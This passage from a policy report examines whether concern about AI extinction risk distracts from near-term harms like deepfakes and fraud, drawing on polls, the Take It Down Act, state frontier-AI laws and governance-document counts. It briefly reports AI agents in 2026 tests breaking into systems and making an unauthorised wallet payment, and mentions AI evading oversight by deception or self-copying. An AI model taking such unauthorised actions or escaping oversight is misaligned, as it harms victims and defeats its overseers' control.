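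The largest gap in the experiments is that Hoes and Gilardi recruited only members of the public. Critics such as Richards and colleagues worry at least as much about legislators, whose time is limited. A committee chair could be as concerned about deepfakes as ever and still schedule a hearing on superintelligence instead. An editor might make the same choice about a front page, or a foundation about a grant.

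When *AI as Normal Technology* came out, Arvind Narayanan, who co-wrote it, said he had been wrong about the distraction argument and had changed his mind more than a year earlier. He drew a similar distinction between distraction in individual opinions, which the experiments address, and distraction among the coalitions that press for policies. He thought neither had happened.

### Grunewald's search for traces in 2023

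Before these experiments, the fullest attempt to check the hypothesis was Erich Grunewald's December 2023 post, which Swoboda and colleagues relied on. Grunewald works in AI governance and described himself as closer to the people worried about existential risk. He complained that both sides asserted their view without looking at any evidence, so he looked for evidence himself. Public interest in existential risk had jumped that spring, after GPT-4 and the two open letters. If that interest drew attention away from present harms, the loss should have been detectable.

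He started with Google searches. Interest in most of the present-day harms and their best-known critics was as high after the spring as before, or higher. To allow for the general growth of interest in AI that year, Grunewald built a simple causal model:

- Interest in AI generally affects interest in existential risk.
- Interest in AI generally also affects interest in each present harm or critic.
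- Interest in existential risk may affect interest in each harm or critic, and this is the effect he wanted to estimate.

He estimated how much searches for each of 14 other topics changed when existential-risk searches rose by one standard deviation (a measure of how much a figure usually varies), holding general interest in AI constant. For ten of the topics, he could not distinguish the effect from zero. Searches for Emily Bender rose by 0.4 standard deviations and those for the Algorithmic Justice League, Joy Buolamwini's organisation, by 0.3. Searches for copyright fell by 0.3.

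Grunewald named copyright as the only topic that may have drawn less interest because of the talk of extinction. His figures suggest the same for "AI ethics", with an estimate of −0.1 and a 95 per cent interval from −0.24 to −0.02, which, like the interval for copyright, is entirely below zero. Searches for both topics rose over the same months, but if the model is right, they would have risen slightly more without the talk of extinction.

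The model may well be wrong. It works only if nothing else pushes two of these topics up or down together, and a single news story can easily do that. Grunewald said that the model was inaccurate and the evidence weak. As a check, he used it to estimate whether interest in existential risk raised interest in people known for warning about it. The estimated effect was positive for Bostrom, Russell and Yudkowsky, but slightly negative for Paul Christiano, another well-known safety researcher.

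Next he counted Twitter followers. Critics who focus on present harms gained followers at least as fast during the spring as before, and Bender, Narayanan and Meredith Whittaker each had a sudden jump. This is good evidence that the dispute did not silence them. It is weaker evidence about attention to the harms themselves, since a critic can gain followers by rebutting a doomsday headline without anybody learning more about fraud.

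Grunewald also listed grants that three organisations concerned with present harms received from the Ford and MacArthur foundations, two large funders of this work. The table shows the total of new grants in 2023 and in the year before the ChatGPT boom for which he had figures for all three organisations.

| Organisation | New grants, 2021 | New grants, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic Justice League | $0.57 million | $1.83 million |
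| AI for the People | $0.50 million | $0.35 million |
| Distributed AI Research Institute (Gebru's) | $2.00 million | $1.10 million |
| Total | $3.07 million | $3.28 million |

Grunewald took the grants as a sign that these groups were not finding it harder to raise money. The total only just supports him, and all of the growth went to one organisation. The other two received less new money than in 2021. The grants cover up to five years, so a smaller figure in one year may only mean that an earlier grant had not run out. He conceded that foundations take months to decide, so a change of mood in the spring might not have affected their budgets yet. In November 2023 ten American philanthropies did announce more than $200 million for work on present harms, but they did not say over what period.

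Grunewald's last comparison was with environmentalism. People who defend attention to existential risk from AI sometimes reply that hardly anyone accuses climate "doomers" of distracting from present environmental harms. Grunewald was less sure that this helped their case. Air pollution contributes to about a tenth of deaths worldwide, and he thought climate change might have taken attention that air pollution deserved. He came to doubt that the question of distraction was important. People who disagree about whether AI could kill everyone will also disagree about what counts as a distraction, so he thought they should argue about the size of the risks.

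He had a point about the argument between experts. But legislators have to divide their time before the experts settle it, so it helps them to know whether a speech about extinction draws attention away from near-term harms. Grunewald's evidence is a reasonable record of the first eight or nine months, and he claimed no more than that.

### Which messages move people

Some campaigners who fear extinction have concluded that they should talk about other subjects. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025), written by four people from advocacy and campaign organisations, describes a test of 18 messages on 1,063 Americans in October 2025. The messages covered six themes: jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. Each respondent saw 15 sets of four messages and picked the most and least compelling in each set.

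Messages about jobs ranked first and those about children second. Existential risk ranked last overall and last or second to last in most groups, although people aged 18 to 24 placed it fourth. The test avoids the problem of separate scales by making people choose between messages, but this means one message can win only if another loses. The ranking measures what might get somebody to sign a petition, not how worried people are in total. In an earlier survey by one of the organisations, around 60 per cent of people said they were concerned about losing control of AI, so many of them presumably take the risk seriously but do not find it a reason to write to their representative.

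The test also had no theme for scams, deepfakes or misinformation, which limits how far its results apply to the harms in the Louisiana case. The theme about children, which performed strongly, comes closest to those harms. In focus groups, people repeatedly brought up teenagers who had died by suicide after long conversations with chatbots.

Trippenbach and colleagues want policies against both catastrophic risk and everyday harm. They propose to build support through everyday concerns, which would make AI a more prominent political issue and create demand for "structural measures". This reverses the distraction hypothesis, because concern about near-term harms would help put existential risk on the agenda. People who prioritize near-term harms might be unhappy with this plan. If it worked, a parent frightened by a chatbot story could end up supporting a law on frontier training runs, and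 whether that law also helped her child would depend on its contents.

### Polls before and after the summer of 2026

The break-ins of 2026 exposed the public to far more bad news about autonomous systems than any experiment could. Polls show no sign that concern about misuse and jobs fell as the news spread. It should have fallen if people have a fixed amount of worry, but the polls do not allow a clean test of this idea.

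Job loss was already the leading worry. In March, before the incidents, seven in ten Americans thought AI would reduce the number of jobs, according to Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). CBS News (2026) found in May that most people, younger and older, expected the same. In the Change Research poll *Americans Feel AI's Impact and Worry About the Future*, Americans describing their worries in their own words mentioned job loss most often, followed by misinformation, deepfakes and the difficulty of knowing what is true. Gallup (2026) found that 79 per cent expect AI to cut jobs over the next decade, a higher share than before.

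At the end of September, after the break-ins, 73 per cent of respondents to a new Quinnipiac University Poll survey, also titled *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), were concerned that AI might threaten human survival. Respondents were still much more worried about people using AI to harm others. Hoes and Gilardi had found the same order of concern two years earlier, and it was unchanged after a summer of incidents with runaway agents.

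Quinnipiac's headline figures for March and September come from different questions, so comparing them cannot show whether the summer raised concern to 73 per cent. Concern about extinction was already high in July 2023, when 70 per cent of American voters in a poll cited by Kestin and Soares agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) shows that worry about AI in general, along with worry about jobs, was also rising in a survey from late June, before the news broke. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) describes a continued rise in September, which may be part of the same trend.

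People seem to want the government to address both kinds of risk. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that eight in ten people in an AP-NORC Center poll said the government should prioritise protecting workers and keeping AI under human control, though they didn't have to choose between the two. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) adds that people had little confidence in either party to manage AI. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that in September most Americans wanted AI development slowed but not stopped, and that jobs were again the most prominent worry.

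Job loss belongs to neither side of the dispute as this report has described it. It is a near-term harm in the broad sense, but it isn't deception, misinformation or harassment, and it can happen without an agent escaping. If any subject is taking public attention from deepfakes, it is more likely to be jobs than extinction. A legislator who followed the polls would probably spend the free month on employment before turning to either the Louisiana pupils or the wallet.

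## How particular AI risks became law

Americans worry more about losing jobs to AI than about fake nudes or runaway agents. Yet Congress has passed a law against fake nudes, and three states have passed laws on catastrophic AI risks. Public worry is evidently only one of the factors that turn a risk into law. The American political scientist John Kingdon gave an influential account of the others in a 1984 book based on interviews with people who worked on federal health and transport policy.

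### A problem, a solution and a political moment

Kingdon described three "streams" that run more or less independently. In the *problem* stream, people use statistics, complaints about existing programmes, and focusing events to persuade officials that some condition needs action. In the *policy* stream, specialists work on solutions, often years before anyone wants them, and drop those that are unworkable, too expensive or unacceptable to politicians. The *political* stream consists of the national mood, pressure from interest groups, and who holds office. A proposal has a serious chance only when a recognised problem, a ready solution and a favourable political moment coincide. They rarely coincide for long, so someone, whom Kingdon called a policy entrepreneur, has to bring them together quickly.

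Thomas Birkland defined focusing events as sudden, fairly rare, usually harmful and concentrated in one place. A plane crash fits this definition well, but AI harms often don't, because fake images and cloned voices reach victims individually through their phones.

An obvious weakness of Kingdon's account is that anyone can look back at a successful law and find three streams that met. It is more informative about failures, where it should be possible to say what was missing.

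In *Looking through a policy window with tinted glasses*, Schiff (2023) studied how American officials first approached AI. He coded 63 federal documents from 2016 to 2020, about 2,300 pages, for the problems, solutions and events they mentioned. He called economic and geopolitical concerns "traditional" and social and ethical ones "transformative". Ethics appeared in 57 of the documents, almost as many as the 59 that discussed innovation. But nearly 96 per cent of the focusing events concerned traditional issues, as did 84 per cent of the indicators, the figures officials cited as signs of a problem. Sexist hiring software and wrongful arrests based on facial recognition were in the news throughout the period, but the documents mentioned very few such cases.

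Schiff suggests that ethical concerns did better when they had a technical fix. Engineers can propose ways to protect privacy, whereas reducing inequality might require changes that American politicians would reject. Officials also tended to justify ethical measures by their usefulness to industry, for example by arguing that people buy more of a technology they trust.

The study is limited because one person did all the coding and because the documents, mostly from the executive branch, reveal little about what legislators thought. Schiff's categories also don't match the division between near-term harms and autonomous-system risks. He counted expert warnings as traditional events, but warnings from people like Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk hardly appeared either. In those years, neither group of concerns took much official attention from the other, and both received less than economic growth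 and competition with other countries.

### The Take It Down Act

In October 2023 a boy in Aledo, Texas, used an AI app to turn photographs of 14-year-old Elliston Berry and several of her friends into nudes, which he shared on Snapchat. Her mother spent months trying to get the pictures removed, and succeeded only after the office of Republican Senator Ted Cruz of Texas contacted Snapchat. The same month, girls at a school in Westfield, New Jersey, learned that classmates had made fake nudes of them. One of the girls, Francesca Mani, began campaigning for new laws.

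Cruz and Amy Klobuchar, a Democratic senator from Minnesota, introduced the Take It Down Act in June 2024. The Senate passed it that December, but the House of Representatives did not vote on it before the session ended, so they had to reintroduce it. In 2025 Melania Trump began campaigning for the bill. The Senate passed it unanimously, the House passed it by 409 votes to 2, and President Trump signed it on 19 May.

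The Act makes it a federal crime to knowingly publish, or threaten to publish, intimate images of someone without consent, whether the images are real or AI-made. Offenders face up to two years in prison, or three if the victim is a minor. Platforms must remove an image within 48 hours of a valid request and make reasonable efforts to find copies. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main American consumer protection agency, enforces the removal duty.

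The opponents were mostly civil liberties groups. The Electronic Frontier Foundation and the Center for Democracy and Technology warned that platforms would delete lawful posts to meet the deadline, and that the Act did too little to deter false complaints. The Cyber Civil Rights Initiative, which campaigns for victims of image abuse, supported the criminal penalties but also worried that platforms would remove lawful posts. Trump gave the critics' case some support when he told Congress that he would use the law himself, saying that nobody was treated worse online.

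Kingdon's account fits this case closely. The problem had victims who could testify. The solution was familiar because copyright owners had been sending takedown notices since 1998 and nearly every state already punished people who shared intimate pictures without consent. Companies such as Meta and Snap supported the bill, which did not restrict how anyone built AI. The bill still failed once because the House ran out of time, and the First Lady's support probably helped it get a vote the second time.

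### The Grok episode

The Act's weaknesses became clear within eight months. From late December 2025, users of X could reply to a woman's photograph and ask the Grok chatbot to undress her, and Grok would post the result publicly. Some of the pictures showed children. The estimate of three million sexualised images in 11 days comes from this period.

The removal duty did not help, because platforms had until 19 May 2026 to comply. Even if it had been in force, each victim would have had to find the pictures and complain. The criminal offence was also written with a human publisher in mind, and it is unclear how it would apply to a company whose own chatbot had made and posted the image.

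Governments responded within days. Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok, and Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, opened an investigation. On 13 January the US Senate unanimously passed the DEFIANCE Act, which would let victims sue people who make or share sexual deepfakes of them. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, began an investigation and then sent a cease-and-desist letter to xAI, Grok's maker. The European Commission opened a case on 26 January under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. X first restricted Grok's image tool on the platform to paying subscribers and later said it had stopped Grok from putting real people in revealing clothes.

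Senators had written the DEFIANCE Act two years before the Grok images, after fake nudes of the singer Taylor Swift spread on the same platform. The Senate had already passed the bill once, and it did so again in response to the Grok images, but the bill still needed to pass the House.

### Catastrophic risk in California, New York and Illinois

No AI catastrophe had killed anyone when Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. The closest thing to a focusing event was a series of warnings from experts. According to Cyprus Mail's *Anthropic supports California AI bill despite ongoing concerns* (2024), the bill would have required safety testing for many models that cost more than $100 million to develop, and required developers to plan how to turn off a model that went wrong. It would also have required annual outside audits.

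Hinton and Bengio supported the bill. OpenAI, Google, Meta and many investors opposed it, as did Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the House. Anthropic first asked for changes and then gave the amended version lukewarm support. Amodei wrote to the governor, Gavin Newsom, that its benefits "likely outweigh its costs" but that "we are not certain of this", as quoted in Campus Technology's *Anthropic Announces Cautious Support for New California AI Regulation Legislation* (2024).

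Newsom vetoed it that September. He objected that the bill selected models by their size and cost and ignored how people would use them, so a dangerous small model could escape the rules. The criticism was reasonable, although a law that also covered small models would have had even more opponents. In Kingdon's terms, many people doubted the problem the bill addressed, and the governor and most of the industry would not accept its solution.

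Newsom then asked a group of academics and other experts for recommendations, and Wiener used their work in a milder bill, SB 53. Anthropic (2025) endorsed the bill, saying that the company would prefer federal rules but that AI would keep advancing without "consensus in Washington". KQED's *SF's Anthropic Backs California AI Safety Bill After Newsom Vetoed 1st Attempt* reports that Anthropic was the first large AI company to support the bill. Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after his veto.

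SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish their safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 15 days, and it protects whistleblowers. It drops the earlier shutdown requirement and audits. A law that only requires disclosure can still address autonomous-system risks. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025) notes that the first plan published under the law by a major company covered loss of control as well as cyberattacks and weapons.

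New York followed a similar path. Assembly member Alex Bores and State Senator Andrew Gounardes sponsored the RAISE Act, which the legislature passed in June 2025. The original text would have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. After industry lobbying, Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on condition that legislators bring it closer to California's law, and the amendments removed the ban. From January 2027, large developers must publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

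Illinois adopted the independent audits that California had dropped. Its SB 315, signed in July 2026, is the first state law to require them annually for large frontier developers, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The audits start in 2028.

Passing the catastrophic-risk laws took several years of work on the solution, a retreat from the most disputed duties, and at least one large company willing to accept the result. It did not take a disaster or even a near miss, since legislators in all three states had voted before OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. Supporters of these laws had no victims to point to and first had to make their remedy acceptable, whereas supporters of the deepfake law could point to sympathetic victims and borrow an existing remedy.

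Winning that acceptance required a high threshold. These laws define a catastrophic risk roughly as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause $1 billion in damage. The wallet payment falls far below this threshold. Some lesser events count as reportable incidents, but a company could dispute in good faith whether the theft of a few test tokens is one of them.

### Bargaining over state laws

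Because the states moved first, the main fight in Washington has been over whether a federal law should override theirs. Lawyers call this preemption.

In May 2025, House Republicans put a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI regulations into a large budget bill. In *Federal Preemption of AI Regulation*, a paper for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, Haykel (2025) found that the ban might cancel state laws in five policy areas, including children's online safety, harms from generative AI, and duties on developers. So the ban threatened laws that both camps cared about.

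Senators' concern for child safety did much to defeat the ban. Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator from Tennessee, negotiated a five-year version with exemptions, then turned against her own amendment. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, quotes her warning that it could let technology companies "continue to exploit kids, creators, and conservatives". The Senate removed the ban by 99 votes to 1, which left California and New York free to go ahead with their catastrophic-risk laws.

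Supporters of an override learned from this. In March 2026, the White House published a framework that would have stopped states from regulating AI development, but it told Congress to leave general child-protection laws alone, including those covering AI-made abuse images. Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states* describes this division. Later proposals kept the exemption, as the table shows.

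| Proposal | State laws on frontier AI | State child-safety laws |
|---|---|---|
| Budget bill, 2025 | Suspended for ten years, later five | At risk, even after amendments |
| White House framework, March 2026 | Overridden | General protections kept |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Overridden on disclosure, audits and incident reports | Kept |
| Anthropic's draft, leaked October 2026 | Overridden on the same subjects; states also barred from suspending models over catastrophic risk | Kept |

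The FRONTIER Act began as the Great American AI Act, a June discussion draft by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. Brad Carson, who runs Americans for Responsible Innovation, told Roll Call (2026) that overriding state laws would be a "generational mistake", because federal minimum standards would become the maximum. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the draft the best federal framework for frontier AI safety yet proposed, but thought that overriding state laws made it worse than nothing.

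The bill they introduced in July offers a good deal in return. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) sets out these duties and powers:

- Large developers publish a safety framework and undergo an annual compliance audit.
- The very largest also hire a government-licensed verifier, who can see unredacted records at any time.
- The Secretary of Commerce can suspend a model's development, release or internal use if it poses an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order lasts up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, with renewal only on a fresh finding.

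Unlike a rule that applies only at release, this power extends to internal models such as the one behind the wallet payment.

Anthropic's draft was weaker than the FRONTIER Act. The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court before it could block a model (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, adds that the court would have to weigh the harm to the developer of blocking the model, but would not be required to weigh the harm of letting it run. The outside evaluators would not need a licence. Hashim does say the draft is better than the Act on company security and on AI that automates AI research.

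The draft was awkward for Anthropic because the company had urged Congress in June not to block state laws without a "rigorous" federal one, as the Miami Herald's *Anthropic urges US not to block state AI laws* reported. Its head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, said the text translated Anthropic's existing proposals for a few congressional offices and did not include everything the company wanted. Mowshowitz (2026) replied in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* that a company circulates a bill to show what it is asking for, so a weak opening request was itself a bad sign. In December Amodei conceded that the override clause had been too broad and said federal rules should serve mainly as a minimum. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reprinted his statement in *Anthropic CEO阿莫迪将亲推美国AI监管护栏，主张联邦规则作为最低标准* (2026).

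### Was one agenda traded for the other?

Under these bills, supporters of catastrophic-risk rules would mostly be trading state laws on catastrophic risk for federal ones. The FRONTIER Act leaves states free to punish people who make fake nudes and to regulate companies that use AI. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reports a critic's charge that the June draft traded away child-safety and civil-rights laws. That charge does not fit the July text, which explicitly protects laws on minors and generally applicable laws.

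The exemptions may still have weakened an alliance. In 2025, people who wanted to protect children had to defeat the whole ban to save their own laws. Now that those laws are safe, they have much less reason to spend effort on California's rules for frontier developers. This hurts people worried about autonomous-system risks, which is the opposite of what the distraction hypothesis predicts.

Efforts to address near-term harms may also have suffered a setback. The June draft incorporated several other bipartisan bills, including one on deterring fraud, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). The nine sections of the July bill deal only with frontier models. The sponsors may have wanted a bill that was easier to pass, and fraud measures can advance as separate bills. But fraud victims who hoped to benefit from the momentum behind frontier legislation have some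 reason to feel left behind.

Child safety is also only part of the near-term agenda. The White House framework says states should not penalise developers when other people use their models unlawfully. This might make it much harder for a state to hold a company responsible for fake nudes of adult women or cloned voices that deceive pensioners.

### The growth-first position

Both camps compete with people who think the government's main job is to let AI develop quickly. David Sacks, one of Trump's advisers on AI, wrote in 2026 that "unnecessary regulation is the biggest threat to innovation in America", as CGTN (2026) reported. R Street, a free-market think tank, defends the position more carefully in *AI Policy in Congress Mid-2025*.

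Legislators introduced more than 1,000 AI bills in the first four months of 2025, most of them in the states. A developer cannot easily train one model for Illinois and another for Texas, so the strictest large state in effect sets the rules for everyone, including people who never voted for its legislators. R Street therefore argues that Congress, rather than the states, should regulate frontier models. It also objects to presuming innovators guilty of hypothetical harms until they prove otherwise. It favors transparency, best practices and targeted liability, adopted gradually, and predicts that a bill that tries to cover everything will "fail under its own weight".

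If Amodei is right about the diseases AI could cure, delay also harms people, though nobody can identify who they are. Compliance is also easier for rich companies. A legal team costing $2 million a year takes 10 per cent of the revenue of a start-up that earns $20 million, but only 0.02 per cent at a company that earns $10 billion. Heavy rules could therefore strengthen the companies whose power worries critics like Gebru. If the United States slowed down and China did not, Americans might also have less influence over how safe the most capable systems are.

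These are good arguments against vague duties and licences for ordinary AI products, but they are weaker against the laws that have passed. The main duties in California and New York apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, which spares start-ups. A company can satisfy both the 15-day and 72-hour deadlines by meeting the shorter one. The Take It Down Act is the sort of narrow measure that R Street recommends. The break-ins of 2026 have also weakened the objection that these laws address hypothetical harms.

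Even the Trump administration has changed its position on AI risk. Bullock dates the change to April 2026, when Anthropic announced its Mythos model and its unprecedented hacking abilities. Until then, the White House had mostly dismissed national security concerns about AI and tried to override state safety laws. The demonstration of these abilities changed more minds in the administration than years of argument about extinction, probably because it matched the geopolitical worries Schiff had found in the earlier documents.

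### Washington and Brussels after the summer of 2026

The break-ins gave supporters of AI rules a focusing event. The quickest official response was a voluntary agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed on 29 September. *What's In A Name?* (2026), by the law firm Arnold & Porter, explains that the administration now uses "Super Intelligence" to mean AI of every kind.

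A task force led by the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the FTC oversees the Accord, according to *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026). The task force told companies to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). On 3 December the companies agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month. Standards for internal controls and reviews by company boards are due in January (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*).

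Under the Accord's deadlines, auditors would be in place more than a year before Illinois requires them. But the Accord sets no penalty for missing a deadline, as Faisal (2026) points out in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*, and a company could choose an undemanding auditor. The commitments with deadlines all concern how companies supervise their own models. They don't directly help someone whose classmates have made fake nudes of her, although the FTC, whose chairman helps run the task force, would also enforce her right to have them removed.

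Binding federal rules depend on the next Congress. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a September draft that combined a duty of care for AI companies with an override of state laws. Newsquawk's *US Senators Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar were close to proposing a bill* (2026) relays a Punchbowl report that the three senators, including Republican leader John Thune, had nearly proposed a bill on advanced AI when disagreements with Anthropic put it on hold. Cruz and Klobuchar had earlier worked on near-term harms as sponsors of the Take It Down Act.

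The Democrats won both houses of Congress in November and take control in January 2027. Before the vote, House Democrats were preparing a select committee on AI with subpoena power, according to IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*. Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) judged that strong AI legislation had become much more likely, but that AI had decided few races. Trump could still veto a bill. The political stream has become more favourable to both agendas, but it is unclear which the new majority will take up first.

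Since August 2026, existing law has allowed the European Commission to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale and fine their providers up to 3 per cent of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as The Next Web reported that month. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum fine is €600 million, compared with New York's $1 million.

The Commission may soon use these powers. On 4 December, Reuters relayed a Bloomberg report that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI that month over their agents' break-ins. Its Grok case, over fake nudes, rests on a separate law, so it can pursue that case alongside the agent investigations if it has enough staff. The agent investigations may be harder because the AI Act exempts research, and some lawyers argue that the exemption covers the tests in which the break-ins happened.

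## How official attention is divided between the risks

Most AI proposals never become law, so statutes show only a small part of what officials pay attention to. Officials also commission studies, draft bills that fail, write guidance for agencies and sign declarations at summits. Researchers have begun to tally the risks these documents mention, and the results depend heavily on who wrote each document and why.

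### What state committees discuss

Thirty-one American states have set up committees to study AI, and 18 of those committees have published reports. *Regulating AI* (Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) compares the reports with 65 works from the AI Risk Repository, an MIT collection of research that classifies AI risks. It counts a risk whenever a report or work mentions it, however briefly.

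The committees and the researchers gave deception similar attention. Misinformation appears in 44 per cent of the reports and 46 per cent of the research, and fraud in 44 and 40 per cent. But AI pursuing its own goals appears in 48 per cent of the research and none of the reports. If each report had a 48 per cent chance of mentioning it, the chance of all 18 leaving it out would be 0.52¹⁸, or about 1 in 130,000. The committees also rarely mentioned some severe risks that don't require an autonomous system. Cyberattacks and weapons appear in 57 per cent of the research but only three of the 18 reports. The committees may therefore have been avoiding extreme scenarios in general, rather than autonomous ones in particular.

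The comparison is a little unfair to the committees. Every document in the repository sets out to classify AI's risks, which is a reason to include unlikely ones. Most committees had other jobs as well. Eleven of the 18 wanted to promote economic growth and ten wanted to improve government services, and a committee deciding whether a state agency should use a chatbot has little reason to discuss an AI takeover. It is more telling that eight committees discussed misinformation and none discussed misaligned goals.

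The committees also divided their attention between both groups of risks and AI's benefits. For each sector, Migineishvili and colleagues gave every report up to two points for how fully it discussed the benefits and up to two for the risks, so each could total at most 36 across the 18 reports. Government services scored 30 for benefits and 21 for risks, and health scored 23 and 17. In agriculture, the committees mentioned no risks.

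The reports were a poor guide to later laws. California and Illinois are among the 18 states, and both have since passed laws on catastrophic AI risk, which their advisers had left out of the reports.

### A map of a thousand documents

The largest count comes from the MIT AI Risk Initiative and Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). Their map, updated in April 2026, covers more than 1,000 laws, bills, regulations, standards and similar documents that deal directly with AI.

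That is too many to read closely by hand, so a language model does the classifying. In a pilot described in CSET's *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape*, the researchers compared five models with six human reviewers on six documents and chose Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model gives each document a score for each of the 24 risks in the repository, which are the same 24 that Saeri and colleagues put to their expert panel:

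- *No coverage*: the document does not mention the risk.
- *Minimal coverage*: it mentions the risk in a few sentences at most, with no specific measures against it.
- *Good coverage*: it sets out measures with clear procedures, usually in a paragraph or more.

Most of the documents in the map are American and in English, and most of the American ones are federal, so the MIT AI Risk Initiative warns against treating the results as representative of the world. Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability*, avoid this problem by using only the 684 federal documents, dated from January 2020 to 20 January 2026. The table shows their counts alongside those for the research and the state reports.

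| Risk | Research | State reports | Federal documents that mention it | Federal documents with good coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False or misleading information | 37% | 44% | 91 (13%) | 25 |
| Disinformation, surveillance and influence | 51% | 50% | 130 (19%) | 50 |
| Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation | 40% | 44% | 160 (23%) | 62 |
| Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | 57% | 16% | 112 (16%) | 48 |
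| Dangerous capabilities | 25% | 11% | 123 (18%) | 40 |
| AI pursuing its own goals | 48% | 0% | 38 (6%) | 10 |

Federal documents mention fraud about four times as often as misaligned goals, and six times as many documents cover fraud well as cover misaligned goals well. Dangerous capabilities get more attention than misaligned goals and more mentions than false information, although some of the 123 documents that mention them are probably about weapons or hackers rather than systems escaping control.

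Harassment is hard to find in these figures because sexual images come under fraud. Child abuse images also come under "toxic content", which only 38 documents mention.

The figure for misaligned goals is the least certain because it is so small. If the model wrongly found this risk in 2 per cent of the documents that do not mention it, that would add about 13 false mentions, a third of the total. A trial on six documents can't rule out an error rate of that size, and the researchers are still validating the method. They have already found that the model overstates coverage wherever a document uses general governance language.

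The paper's appendix also mistakenly prints the definitions of fraud and cyberattacks under each other's headings, probably because of a typesetting slip. If the model used the swapped definitions, the true figures for fraud would be 112 and 48. Fraud would still have about three times as many mentions as misaligned goals.

### Why a mention is not a commitment

The 684 documents include bills that Congress never passed. Of the documents in the full map that are written as binding law, 44 per cent are in force, 43 per cent are defunct and 12 per cent are still proposals, according to *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* in the newsletter learnbydoingwithsteven.

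Every document also counts equally. A federal law in the collection on flood forecasting, which suggests AI as a possible subject for research fellowships, counts as much as a presidential order on AI. The FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a dangerous model, but it would add no more to a count like this than a bill asking an agency to write a report.

Good coverage of a risk means only that documents discuss it in detail. Hung and colleagues found that some documents require agencies to draw up a plan for managing security flaws but include no criteria for judging it. Franklin (2026), in *Most AI Governance Doesn't Govern*, tried to account for enforcement by scoring 21 laws and other instruments against 29 types of risk. An instrument got three points only if it included a way to enforce its measures, and the average score was 0.64. The scores are one person's judgements,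 but they support the suspicion that officials name many more risks than they act on.

The map may also understate protection, because it leaves out laws that do not deal specifically with AI. A swindler who clones a voice breaks the same fraud laws as one who does an impression. Hung and colleagues found that only 20 per cent of the federal documents on AI fraud mention finance, an industry that experts rated extremely vulnerable to it, but that count excludes the many fraud rules banks already have to follow. Much less existing law deals with a system that its owners cannot stop. The federal figures therefore probably understate protection against near-term harms more than protection against autonomous-system risks.

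### Four summits

International meetings initially gave more attention to autonomous-system risks than to near-term harms. According to TIME, the AI summits began as a place for governments to coordinate against threats from advanced AI. At the first, in November 2023, 28 countries and the European Union signed *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK Government, 2023). It refers to "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" and to possible catastrophic harm. It also covers bias, privacy, deceptive content and disinformation, but its plan for further work focuses on the most advanced systems.

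Six months later in Seoul, ministers went further on autonomous systems. According to the UK Government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, 27 nations agreed to develop shared thresholds for severe risks. Their two examples were AI helping someone obtain chemical or biological weapons and AI evading human oversight, for instance by deceiving people or copying itself. But the summit's agenda was also broader than before. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a history of British AI policy, notes that the leaders' declaration called for innovation and inclusivity alongside safety.

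Safety was the subject of the whole first AI summit, but it was part of just one of five workstreams at the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) lists the workstreams as public goods, jobs, culture, global governance, and "trust, safety and security". Transformer's *Leaked* criticized a draft of the summit's statement because it "barely mentions AI risks". Business Standard reports that 58 countries signed the final version and that the United States and Britain refused.

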